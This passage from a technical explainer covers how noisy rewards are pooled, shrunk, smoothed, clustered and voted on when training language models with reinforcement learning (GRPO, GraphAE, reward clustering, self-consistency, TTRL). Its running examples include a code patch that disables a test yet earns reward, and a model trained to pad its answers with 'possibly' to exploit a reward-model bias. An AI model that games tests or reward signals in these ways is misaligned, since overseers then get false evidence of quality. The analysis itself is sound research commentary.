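| 3 | 0.69 | 4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |

When t is 1, partial pooling is only slightly better than full pooling. It mainly protects against a bad cluster, since at t = 3 full pooling doubles the error and partial pooling still lowers it. Partial pooling also keeps the outputs in a cluster in their original order, so the model can learn small differences between them during training.

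A rare bad output remains a problem because the weight w is chosen to be best for the average output. In the earlier cluster of seven good patches and one that disables the test, t² was 4.5 and s² was 3.5, so the best w is 0.56. The disabling patch has a true quality of 0, but its expected reward is 2.3, compared with 5.25 under full pooling. Its squared error is 6.7, far below the 28 of full pooling but almost twice the 3.5 of separate scoring.

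A developer also has to know t² and s², but the variance of the scores in a cluster estimates only their sum. For the eight equally good patches, that variance is 3.4. If the developer knows that s² is 3.5, the estimate of t² is zero, and full pooling is correct. If the developer instead estimates s² by having the judge grade the same patch repeatedly, the estimate includes the scoring noise of 1.0 but not the output-specific error of 2.5. The estimate of t² is then 2.4, w is 0.7, and the unlucky sixth patch gets a reward of 3.9 instead of the 6 that all eight patches deserve.

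### James–Stein and empirical Bayes

Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that when someone measures three or more quantities with normally distributed errors, leaving the measurements as they are isn't the best choice. Another estimate has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Willard James and Stein gave a formula for one in 1961. With p quantities, an error variance of s² and a target chosen in advance,

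estimate = target + (1 - (p - 2)s²/D) × (measurement - target)

where D is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the target. For the eight patches, with a target of 6 and s² = 3.5, D is 24 and the factor in front is 1 - 21/24, or 0.125. The grade of 3 becomes 5.6 and the grades of 8 become 6.25. The guarantee covers the total error over all eight and allows any single estimate to get worse.

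Empirical Bayes treats the true qualities as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution's mean and variance from the data, and combines it with each measurement. If the distributions are normal, the result is the weighted average above. The method assumes that the qualities are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before scoring distinguishes one from the others. A developer who sees that one patch edits the test file has such knowledge, and should remove that patch from the cluster whatever its score.

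Two recent methods apply shrinkage to the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline, but not to single rewards. This average is noisy when there are few rollouts per prompt. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moves it towards the average over all prompts in the batch. The best weight on the batch average is v/(v + u), where v is the error variance of a prompt's average and u is the variance of the true averages across prompts. Suppose pass-or-fail rewards have a variance of 0.15 within a prompt, and true success rates have a variance of 0.10 across prompts. With four rollouts, v is 0.0375 and the batch average gets a weight of 0.27. With sixteen rollouts, the weight falls to 0.09.

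Zeng and colleagues compute both averages without the rollout under comparison, so the expected update stays the same. In four experiments, the variance of the update fell by 11% to 67% relative to the ordinary leave-one-out baseline. With two, four and eight rollouts, a small Qwen model trained with the method scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher on grade-school mathematics problems than one trained with the best rival baseline, averaged over five training runs. With a learned reward model, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 55.3% to 56.7%.

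*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each group's baseline towards a running average over the whole training run. As a result, a group in which every rollout fails still produces an update. GRPO gives every rollout in such a group an advantage of zero, but EBPO's baseline stays above zero, so each failure counts slightly against the model. Shrinkage should matter less as groups grow, and the results are consistent with this. With eight rollouts per prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 54.3% with GRPO. With sixteen the figures were 64.6% and 63.2%, and with thirty-two they were 62.4% and 62.9%. The 11-point gain at eight probably overstates the benefit, because GRPO scored 58.7% with only four rollouts, and doubling the rollouts should not make it worse.

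A better baseline would still leave the sixth patch five points behind the best ones. Correcting that gap requires a rule for deciding which rollouts' rewards to pool.

### GraphAE: similarity from inside the reward model

A reward model first turns a response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer then reduces the list to a single score. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use the list to decide how much two responses should influence each other. Their method, GraphAE, links every pair of responses in a rollout group with a weight

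K(i,j) = exp(-distance² / 2h²)

The distance is between the two hidden states, and h sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The weight is 1 for identical hidden states and approaches 0 for very different ones. GraphAE then replaces the original rewards r with new rewards x that make the following sum as small as possible:

sum over responses of (x(i) - r(i))² + k × sum over pairs of K(i,j)(x(i) - x(j))²

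The left part penalizes moving away from the original rewards. The right part penalizes giving different rewards to similar responses, and the smoothing strength k (unrelated to the number of clusters in ARIA) sets the balance. Setting the derivative for each x(i) to zero gives

x(i) + k × sum over j of K(i,j)(x(i) - x(j)) = r(i)

These equations are linear. Let L be the matrix with each response's total link weight on the diagonal and -K(i,j) elsewhere. The equations then become (I + kL)x = r, with the solution

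x = (I + kL)⁻¹ r

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, the link between the first two has a weight of 0.9, the third has no links, and k = 1. The equations for the linked pair are

x(1) + 0.9(x(1) - x(2)) = 1

x(2) + 0.9(x(2) - x(1)) = 0

Adding the two equations shows that x(1) and x(2) still sum to 1. Subtracting them gives 2.8(x(1) - x(2)) = 1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.36. The three new rewards are about 0.68, 0.32 and 0.5.

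This is partial pooling with soft clusters. If n responses all have links of weight c to one another and none to the rest, GraphAE moves each score towards the group's average with w = 1/(1 + nkc). This is the best weight when nkc = s²/t², so k should be large when scores are noisy and small when similar responses differ in quality. GraphAE doesn't estimate either variance. Li and colleagues used k = 1 for one model and 0.5 for another, and reported similar results over a broad range. With k fixed, GraphAE shrinks the scores of eight linked patches towards their average more than it shrinks the scores of two, although the best weight is the same for both.

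GraphAE sets h to the median distance within the group, and a pair at that distance gets a weight of e^(-1/2), or about 0.61. About half of the pairs in every group therefore have weights of at least 0.61, whether the group holds eight near-identical patches or eight unrelated essays. A high weight means that two responses are alike compared with others in their group, but they may still be too different to share a reward.

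### What GraphAE gained, and from what

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general user requests, with eight rollouts per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. On Arena-Hard, Qwen won 45.7% of comparisons before training, 51.5% after GRPO and 57.8% after GRPO with GraphAE, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. On AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended requests, GraphAE raised the win rate from 35.9% to 44.2%. On MT-Bench it made almost no difference (7.84 against 7.85 out of 10). Llama gained less. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 35.5% to 36.0%, or from 34.9% to 37.6% after correcting for answer length.

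Li and colleagues tested whether shrinking the reward differences without using the hidden states would produce the same gains. They moved every reward the same fraction of the way towards the group average. On AlpacaEval with the length correction, moving the rewards by 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% gave scores of 36.1%, 36.4%, 35.1% and 34.5%, compared with 36.3% for plain GRPO and 42.9% for GraphAE.

They attribute the decline under heavy smoothing to the loss of useful contrasts, but their formula for GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Uniform smoothing shrinks the advantages and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the division cancels the smoothing. Unless the code omits that division, all five GRPO figures come from the same method, and their spread of almost two points shows how much training runs differ by chance. GraphAE's gain of 6.6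 points on the same measure is well outside that spread. The division doesn't cancel GraphAE's effect because GraphAE shrinks some differences more than others.

Three further tests changed the source of the links and kept the rest of the method:

- Links based on how close two scores were gave about the same results as plain GRPO.
- Links based on the hidden states of the model in training gave moderate gains. Those states reflect what a response says but not how well a reward model would rate it.
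- Links based on the reward model's hidden states, but shuffled so that each response got another response's hidden state, made the model worse than plain GRPO on every measure.

The shuffled links are the clearest evidence that similarity matters. They have the same strengths as the real links but connect responses at random, so smoothing mixes the rewards of good and bad responses. In the break-even condition, shuffling leaves s² unchanged but makes t² much larger.

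GraphAE's gain also depended on the reward model. With Eurus-RM-7B, an older model in which distance between hidden states predicts score differences less well, the improvement on Arena-Hard was 2.9 points instead of 6.3.

Li and colleagues also compared the average reward of matched rollout groups from GRPO and GraphAE. GraphAE's average was 10.4 higher for prompts where GRPO's rewards had a standard deviation above 7.5, and slightly lower where that standard deviation was below 5. They conclude that smoothing helps most when scores are noisy, as one would expect from the formula for w. But part of this pattern may be chance. A group with a very wide spread probably contains a few unusually bad responses, and a new set of responses to the same prompt would often do better under any method.

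Their examples include a pair of responses that should not have been so closely linked. A user asks for a table of the numbers from 1 to 5 and their running sums. One response correctly lists 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and another puts 15 in every row. The link between them has a weight of 0.903. The reward model scored the wrong table at 1.400 and the correct one at 1.322, and GraphAE lowered the wrong table's score to 1.361. Li and colleagues present this as a successful correction, and the change is in the right direction. But a link can only narrow the gap between two scores and carries no information about which response is right. If the reward model had ranked the tables correctly, the same link would have raised the wrong table's score.

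### Oversensitive reward models

The test with links based on scores suggests that similar scores are a poor guide to what belongs together. Viswanathan and colleagues nevertheless work from scores alone. They treat small differences as meaningless and remove them, rather than pulling similar scores closer together.

They measure a reward model's discriminative ability and its specificity. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses have scores within ε of each other. A model with low specificity is oversensitive. In the Wimbledon answers, the 18-point gap between Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, both correct, is a failure of specificity, and Jack Sock's half-point lead over Farah is a failure of discriminative ability. Accuracy on pairs of better and worse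 responses cannot detect oversensitivity, because those pairs never contain two equally good responses.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that even a reward model with a perfect ranking can be oversensitive. Suppose that every response is either good, with a true value of 1, or bad, with a true value of 0, and that the score adds an error spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5. Good responses then score between 0.5 and 1.5 and bad ones between -0.5 and 0.5, so a good response always scores higher. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1,

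discriminative ability = 1 - ε²/2

specificity = 2ε - ε²

A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. The average of the two is 1/2 + ε - 3ε²/4, which is highest at ε = 2/3, where the measures are 7/9 and 8/9. Their average there is 5/6, the most that raw scores can reach under this model of the errors. Replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes both measures perfect.

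The perfect result depends on putting the threshold exactly in the gap. A threshold through the middle of the good responses would separate half of all pairs of equally good responses. With normally distributed errors there is no gap, but Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the best single threshold still gives a higher average than raw scores at every tolerance below 1. That average gives equal weight to two different failures, so it can hide a substantial loss. Suppose the good and bad responses are two standard deviations of error apart. Raw scores put the good response higher in 92% of pairs and the bad one higher in the other 8%. Thresholding reduces these reversals to about 2.5%, but it also produces ties in 27% of pairs, leaving the good response strictly higher in only 71%.

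### Merging scores with dropout

Real responses come in more than two grades, and nobody knows where the thresholds between grades should be. Reward clustering, a method from Viswanathan and colleagues, sets these thresholds separately for each group of responses.

1. The reward model scores each response normally, and then four more times with 2% of its connections switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
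2. For each pair of responses, the method treats the two scores as normally distributed and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a margin Δ.
3. It merges responses into clusters, and only allows a cluster if that probability exceeds a limit p for every pair in it.
4. It orders the clusters by average score and gives their members whole-number rewards in that order.

For the two Skywork reward models Δ was 10 points and p was 0.8. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these settings using thirteen handwritten prompts.

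With those settings, the method would not fix the Wimbledon example. If the three answers were the only responses, Djokovic would stay in his own cluster, because his score is 18 points from Farah's. Farah and Sock are half a point apart, so they would merge unless dropout moved their scores by more than about five points. Djokovic would then get the higher reward, and the other correct answer would get the same reward as the wrong one.

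Higher uncertainty estimates from dropout make merging less likely, because two uncertain scores are less likely to be within Δ of each other. If two scores are four points apart and dropout gives each a standard deviation of three points, the probability of a difference below ten is 0.92, and the responses merge. If the standard deviation is eight, the probability is 0.59, and they stay apart. Partial pooling, by contrast, pools more when scores are noisier.

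Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the Ties portion of RewardBench 2, where each prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. The table gives percentages before and after clustering, with the tolerance set to 10% of each prompt's spread of scores. The last column uses the benchmark's own, stricter measure, which is the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

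| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Every correct answer above every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

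Clustering raised the average for all four models. The losses in the last column are larger than those in discriminative ability because one tie between a correct and a wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt. Skywork V1's ranking was already almost perfect, so clustering made it worse while somewhat reducing the number of false distinctions.

### What merging did in training

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the model learns from the rewards. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rewards from models they had built with a known flaw. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward models favored a response that followed instructions correctly over one that did not. The remaining 10% or 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly" over confident wording when both responses were equally correct.

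When 20% of the comparisons favored hedging, the model trained on raw scores followed instructions better at first, then filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate. In answer to a riddle, it suggested "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" after 32 training steps, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to one sentence after another. The model trained on merged scores hedged much less and kept its accuracy. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, a simpler remedy, worked well when 10% of the comparisons favored hedging but failed badly at 20%. Merging helps here because hedging earns only a small bonus on top of a large reward for correctness. If that bonus is too small to move a response into a higher cluster, hedging doesn't increase the reward.

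A second experiment used four existing reward models and 60,000 prompts, half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations. Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same Llama model with two strengths of KL penalty, running each setting three times, and tested it on three benchmarks. Merging was better in 10 of the 24 comparisons. In the other 14, the two averages were close enough that their one-standard-deviation ranges overlapped, but this is a weak test with only three runs per setting. On MATH, a set of competition problems, merging Skywork V2's scores under the stronger penalty lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%. The ranges overlapped there only because one run collapsed and raised the standard deviation to 28.3. Runs with raw scores sometimes collapsed too.

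On MATH, merging helped most clearly when training on raw scores made the model worse. The Llama model solved 47.2% of the problems before training. Under the weaker penalty, training on GRM's raw scores lowered that to 39.5%, while training on merged scores lowered it only to 45.9%. With ArmoRM, the figures were 19.1% and 38.0%. With Skywork V1, whose raw scores did no harm, merging added 1.6 points under the weaker penalty and 0.7 under the stronger one. In these tests, merging mostly limited the damage from a poor reward model, and it increased training time by 15%.

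### Similar content and similar scores

GraphAE and reward clustering fail on different patches. Suppose the judge notices that one patch disables the test and grades it 0. GraphAE would probably raise its reward, because its text is nearly the same as that of the honest patches. Reward clustering would leave it with the lowest reward. For the honest patch that got a 3 because of its variable names, GraphAE would correctly raise the reward towards those of the other seven, but reward clustering would do so only with a margin wide enough to cover the difference in grades. With a margin of two points and no dropout, the eight grades could split into 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The patches would then get rewards of 0, 1 and 2, although all eight are equally good.

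A margin of six points would put all eight in one cluster, but it would also merge them with anything else that scored in the same range. An honest patch with an unlucky 4 would get the same reward as an unrelated patch that deserves a 4. Pooling by similar content can correct large errors, but it can also erase large real differences. Merging by score changes only small differences, so it does little to correct large errors and poses little risk to large real differences.

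Merging can remove small differences that matter, and it removes them most completely when the judge measures them well. Suppose patches with clear error messages are truly half a point better than patches without them, and the margin is two points. If the judge's typical error is also two points, the better patches will land in a higher cluster slightly more often, and over many steps the model can still learn to write them. If the judge's typical error is only a tenth of a point, patches of both kinds will always be within the margin, so a group that contains only these patches will form a single cluster and all their advantages will be zero.

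The same thing can happen late in training, because a model's responses to a prompt tend to become more alike as it improves. More groups then collapse into one cluster and stop contributing to the update. In the hedging experiment, the model trained on merged scores gave the same answer to the riddle at step 112 as at step 64. This is useful when the model has nothing left to learn except the reward model's bias toward "possibly", but it holds the model back when real improvements remain. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that merging may lower a model's peak ability by slowing learning.

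## Majority votes over one model's sampled answers

GraphAE and reward clustering adjust scores that a reward model has already given. When a task ends in a short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a developer can take a majority vote over the model's attempts instead of scoring them. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The model samples its words at random, so its reasoning differs between attempts. Correct solutions all reach the same answer, and the method relies on the model making different enough mistakes that its wrong answers are scattered.

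The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Answers are first put into a common format so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same number.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Tidying isn't enough when the answers are sentences. Suppose the developer asks the coding model eight times what causes the bug. Five replies give the cause as a loop that runs one step too far, two as an empty list, and one as a missing file. Because no two replies are worded identically, a count of exact strings would give eight answers with one vote each.

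The usual solution is to put two answers in the same cluster only if each implies the other. A language model trained to judge inference takes the question and both answers as input and checks for implication in each direction. Requiring it in only one direction would be too loose. For example, "the loop runs too far when the list is empty" implies "the loop runs too far", but the reverse isn't true, and the two diagnoses could lead to different repairs.

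Once the answers are in clusters, their spread gives a measure of the model's uncertainty. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c,

semantic entropy = -sum over clusters of p(c) log₂ p(c)

This is 0 when all eight answers mean the same thing, 1.3 for the split of five, two and one, and 3 when all eight differ. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect answers that a model had made up, reasoning that invented details change from one attempt to the next.

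If a model gives the same answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 test of this by Tan and colleagues, who measured how often semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. The figure was 88% for errors that varied between samples and 46% for errors that all fifteen samples shared, where 50% is chance.

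### What more samples can fix

A vote can go wrong because the sample was unlucky, or because the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the answer the model gives most often is wrong (a false majority) and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote over m samples picks some answer other than the model's most common one. The chance U that the vote is wrong is then

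U = B + (1 - 2B)V

When B is 0, U = V, so the vote fails only through bad luck. When B is 1, U = 1 - V, and only bad luck can produce the right answer. With more than two possible answers, U is at least 1 - V in this second case, because an unlucky vote may land on another wrong answer.

More samples shrink V very quickly. If the model answers correctly with probability ρ, and the samples are independent,

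V ≤ exp(-2m(ρ - 1/2)²)

Doubling the number of samples squares this bound. At ρ = 0.7, it falls from 0.077 for 32 samples to 0.006 for 64. It falls much more slowly when the two answers are almost equally likely. At ρ = 0.55, a vote over 65 samples still picks the less common answer about one time in five. B doesn't depend on m.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on easy prompts, which make up 70% of the total, and 30% of the time on hard prompts, which make up the rest. The table shows how often a majority vote is correct.

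| Samples per prompt | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Average accuracy rises towards 0.70 and stops there, since 30% of prompts have a false majority. Over the same range, accuracy on the hard prompts falls from 0.30 to zero, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna found in 2026 that voting also lowered the accuracy of two real small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell on 56.6% of the questions for one model and on 65.7% for the other.

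When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half the time, depending on how often the model repeats the same mistake. A correct answer given in 30% of attempts wins easily if every other attempt gives a different wrong answer, but it loses if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer.

### Reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Althoubi found that a model's mistakes become more alike across samples when it reasons at length before answering. The study used Qwen3 because a setting in the prompt switches its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually differ in training data and size as well, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.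 Four models from two other families brought the total to 74,944 samples.

The measure is a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n of the samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a,

collision index = sum over wrong answers of n(a)(n(a) - 1) / [n(n - 1)]

If five wrong samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. The index is 1 if all the wrong answers agree and 0 if they all differ. The table gives averages over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

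| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of ten increases would be about one in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the comparisons involve only two models and many of the differences are within sampling error. The largest increase, for AMC at 32B, is based on very few problems.

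Part of the increase could have come from the choice of problems. A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the problems it still gets wrong at least twice are mostly hard ones. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model erred at least twice in both settings. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, so the choice of problems explains little of the increase.

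Reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 without reasoning and 339 with it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because both settings used the same four options on GPQA-Diamond and the same ten on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers were still more concentrated on a few of those options when reasoning was on. A fixed bias toward one option, such as C, could not explain the difference, since the weights were also the same.

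On MATH-500, going from one sample to a majority vote over eight removed a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the four others, counting each setting of Qwen3 as a separate model. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and had far fewer errors to remove.

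Reasoning has two effects on the vote that roughly cancel. It makes wrong answers agree more, which hurts the vote on problems the model usually gets wrong, but it also leaves fewer such problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Where some but fewer than half of the samples were correct, the vote found the right answer for 9.8% of problems when models reasoned and 14.4% when they didn't. This difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few problems to rule out chance.

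### Giving confident answers more votes

Althoubi found no significant improvement over a plain majority vote from giving more weight to attempts in which the model seemed confident, as a developer might do if agreement is an unreliable guide. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes with eight models and five benchmarks, using signals such as the probability of the answer's words, the length of the response and the number of hedging phrases. Of the 280 comparisons, five showed a significant improvement before correction for the number of tests, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance alone. None did after correction.

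Weighting failed mostly because the weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, a small benefit would be hard to detect. Althoubi also used only eight samples per problem and did not test methods that discard low-confidence attempts entirely.

High confidence can even count as evidence against an answer. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals together. For the 8B model, a higher probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. One explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how strongly the reasoning led to that answer rather than whether it is correct.

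### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

The bound on V assumes that samples are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities for each question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether that assumption can explain the agreement among samples when a vote goes wrong. Their data contain several separate votes on each question, so they set one vote aside and used the others to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated and real wrong votes.

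The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement for each of five models with downloadable weights, on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME competition problems. A stable preference for one wrong answer, which is what B = 1 describes, is enough to explain a wrong consensus in these models. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of that preference but does not change it.

For GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The rest may come from how the data were collected. The GPT-4.1 votes were produced by 53 people, mostly students on one course, who each wrote their own prompts, whereas the other five models always received the same prompt. If different prompts favor different wrong answers, averaging over prompts will understate the agreement within each vote. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from one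 vote to the next, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data had. They note that the comparison can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of how the samples were collected.

GPT-4.1-mini's votes were also unstable. Between two votes of 50 samples each, the winning answer changed on 40% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 82% of AIME problems. If prompts are partly responsible, a developer might try varying them to keep a wrong answer from winning the vote.

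### Varying the prompt

Nitarach tested varied prompts in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem. With the same prompt for all eight, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then replaced some of the eight prompts with versions that instructed the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or identify the type of problem before solving it. The score was 40 with three or five prompts replaced, and 38 with six.

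Nitarach concludes that more variety makes the results worse. However, each mix had only one run, and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. The experiment does rule out a large benefit from variety. The alternative prompts were somewhat weaker, scoring 37, 39 and 36 when all eight attempts used the same prompt, so a mix has to gain enough from variety to make up for less accurate attempts.

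Nitarach explains the failure by saying that the errors were already uncorrelated, citing nineteen negative estimates of their correlation. These estimates can't show this, because the formula behind them returns -1/(N - 1) for any problem with both right and wrong attempts, where N is the number of attempts. Eight attempts at such a problem always give -0.143. The correlation that limits a vote arises from differences between problems, so it can't be measured from attempts at one problem. In the example with easy and hard prompts, attempts at any given prompt are independent, but across all prompts their errors have a correlation of 0.14.

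Choosing better among sampled answers could raise scores more than improving the prompts. The organizers found that with twenty attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b reached the correct answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while the best run with voting solved 42. Part of the gap arises because twenty attempts give the model more chances than the eight used for voting. The rest comes from problems where the model found the correct answer but it lost the vote.

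### Using the majority answer as a training label

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the majority vote as a reward. It starts with questions that have no answer key, often the same questions the model will later be tested on. The model typically makes 32 or 64 attempts at each question, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Attempts that end in this answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. GRPO then updates the model, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

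Of the eight diagnoses of the bug, the five that name the loop would get a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.625, so before division by the standard deviation, the advantage is 0.375 for each of the five and -0.625 for each of the three. The model becomes more likely to name the loop, whether or not the loop is the cause.

The gains from TTRL can be large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the single-attempt score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on the 2024 AIME problems. A vote over sixteen attempts by the original model scored 65.0% and 19.2%, so on MATH-500 the trained model did better with one attempt than the original did with sixteen.

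Only part of this improvement is new mathematical skill. After training on the 30 AIME problems alone, the same model scored 65.5% on MATH-500, most of the way to the 73.0% it reached by training on MATH-500 itself. Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 36.4% on AIME under a limit of 2,560 tokens per response. A model that strong is unlikely to fail every problem for lack of ability, so it probably learned to finish within the limit and state its answer in the expected form.

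TTRL treats the winning answer as certain, however narrow its lead. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, use the clusters less rigidly, to decide which steps of a long task deserve credit. Their method, SIOP, trains agents that search for documents over several turns before answering a question. It groups the final answers of all rollouts by two-way implication and gives each cluster a weight based on its share of the rollouts. It raises the weight if the documents the agent found support the answer. A turn then earns

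turn reward = cluster weight × (log probability of the cluster's answers after the turn - log probability before it)

Suppose a rollout ends in a cluster with a weight of 0.6, and one search doubles the probability of that cluster's answers from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward for that search is 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42. A search that makes the eventual answer less likely gets a negative reward. The final turn also gets the cluster weight as a reward, so answers from large, well-supported clusters are rewarded more.

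On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way gave exactly the expected answer 36.0% of the time, compared with 34.4% for TTRL and 37.1% for GRPO with the true answers. The 8-billion-parameter model matched GRPO with the true answers at 38.8%, compared with 37.4% for TTRL. Removing the adjustment for supporting documents lowered the smaller model's score to 34.7%, which suggests that the share of votes alone contributed little. The method credits each turn for progress towards the answer its own rollout gave, so it also rewards every search that led towards a wrong but popular answer.

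### How training entrenches a false majority

A false majority in ordinary voting produces one wrong answer, but in TTRL it also changes the model. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 attempts share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. The 18 get a reward of 1 and the ten correct attempts get 0, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The false majority is then larger in the next vote, which makes the same wrong label even more likely to win. When all 32 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so this question's own rewards cannot bring the right answer back.

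In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, this process would drive accuracy to 1 on the easy prompts and to 0 on the hard ones. A single attempt would then be right 70% of the time instead of 58%, but the model would no longer give any right answers to hard prompts. Before training, it gave them in three attempts out of ten, so a good checker could have found them.

This calculation treats prompts separately, while real models apply what they learn from one problem to others. Wang and colleagues found that adapted models solved some problems that the original model's majority vote had missed, but failed on some that it had solved. Llama-3.2-3B still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its original majority vote had solved.

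When most majority answers are wrong, training can collapse. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2025 AIME problems, where the majority-vote labels were almost all wrong from the start. Agreement among the sampled answers rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Liao and colleagues saw a milder decline on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

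Reward accuracy is a poor warning sign because most rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose that wrong answer appears in only five of 32 attempts, the right answer appears in three, and the remaining 24 are scattered over other wrong answers. Those 24 correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In Shen and colleagues' run on MATH-500, about 94% of rewards were correct by the end, and 82% of the errors that remained were rewards for wrong answers.

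### Abstaining when the consensus is weak

The votes alone can't show whether the majority answer is wrong, because a split of 18 to 10 looks the same whichever answer is right. But they do show how close the vote was, and one group of remedies uses this margin.

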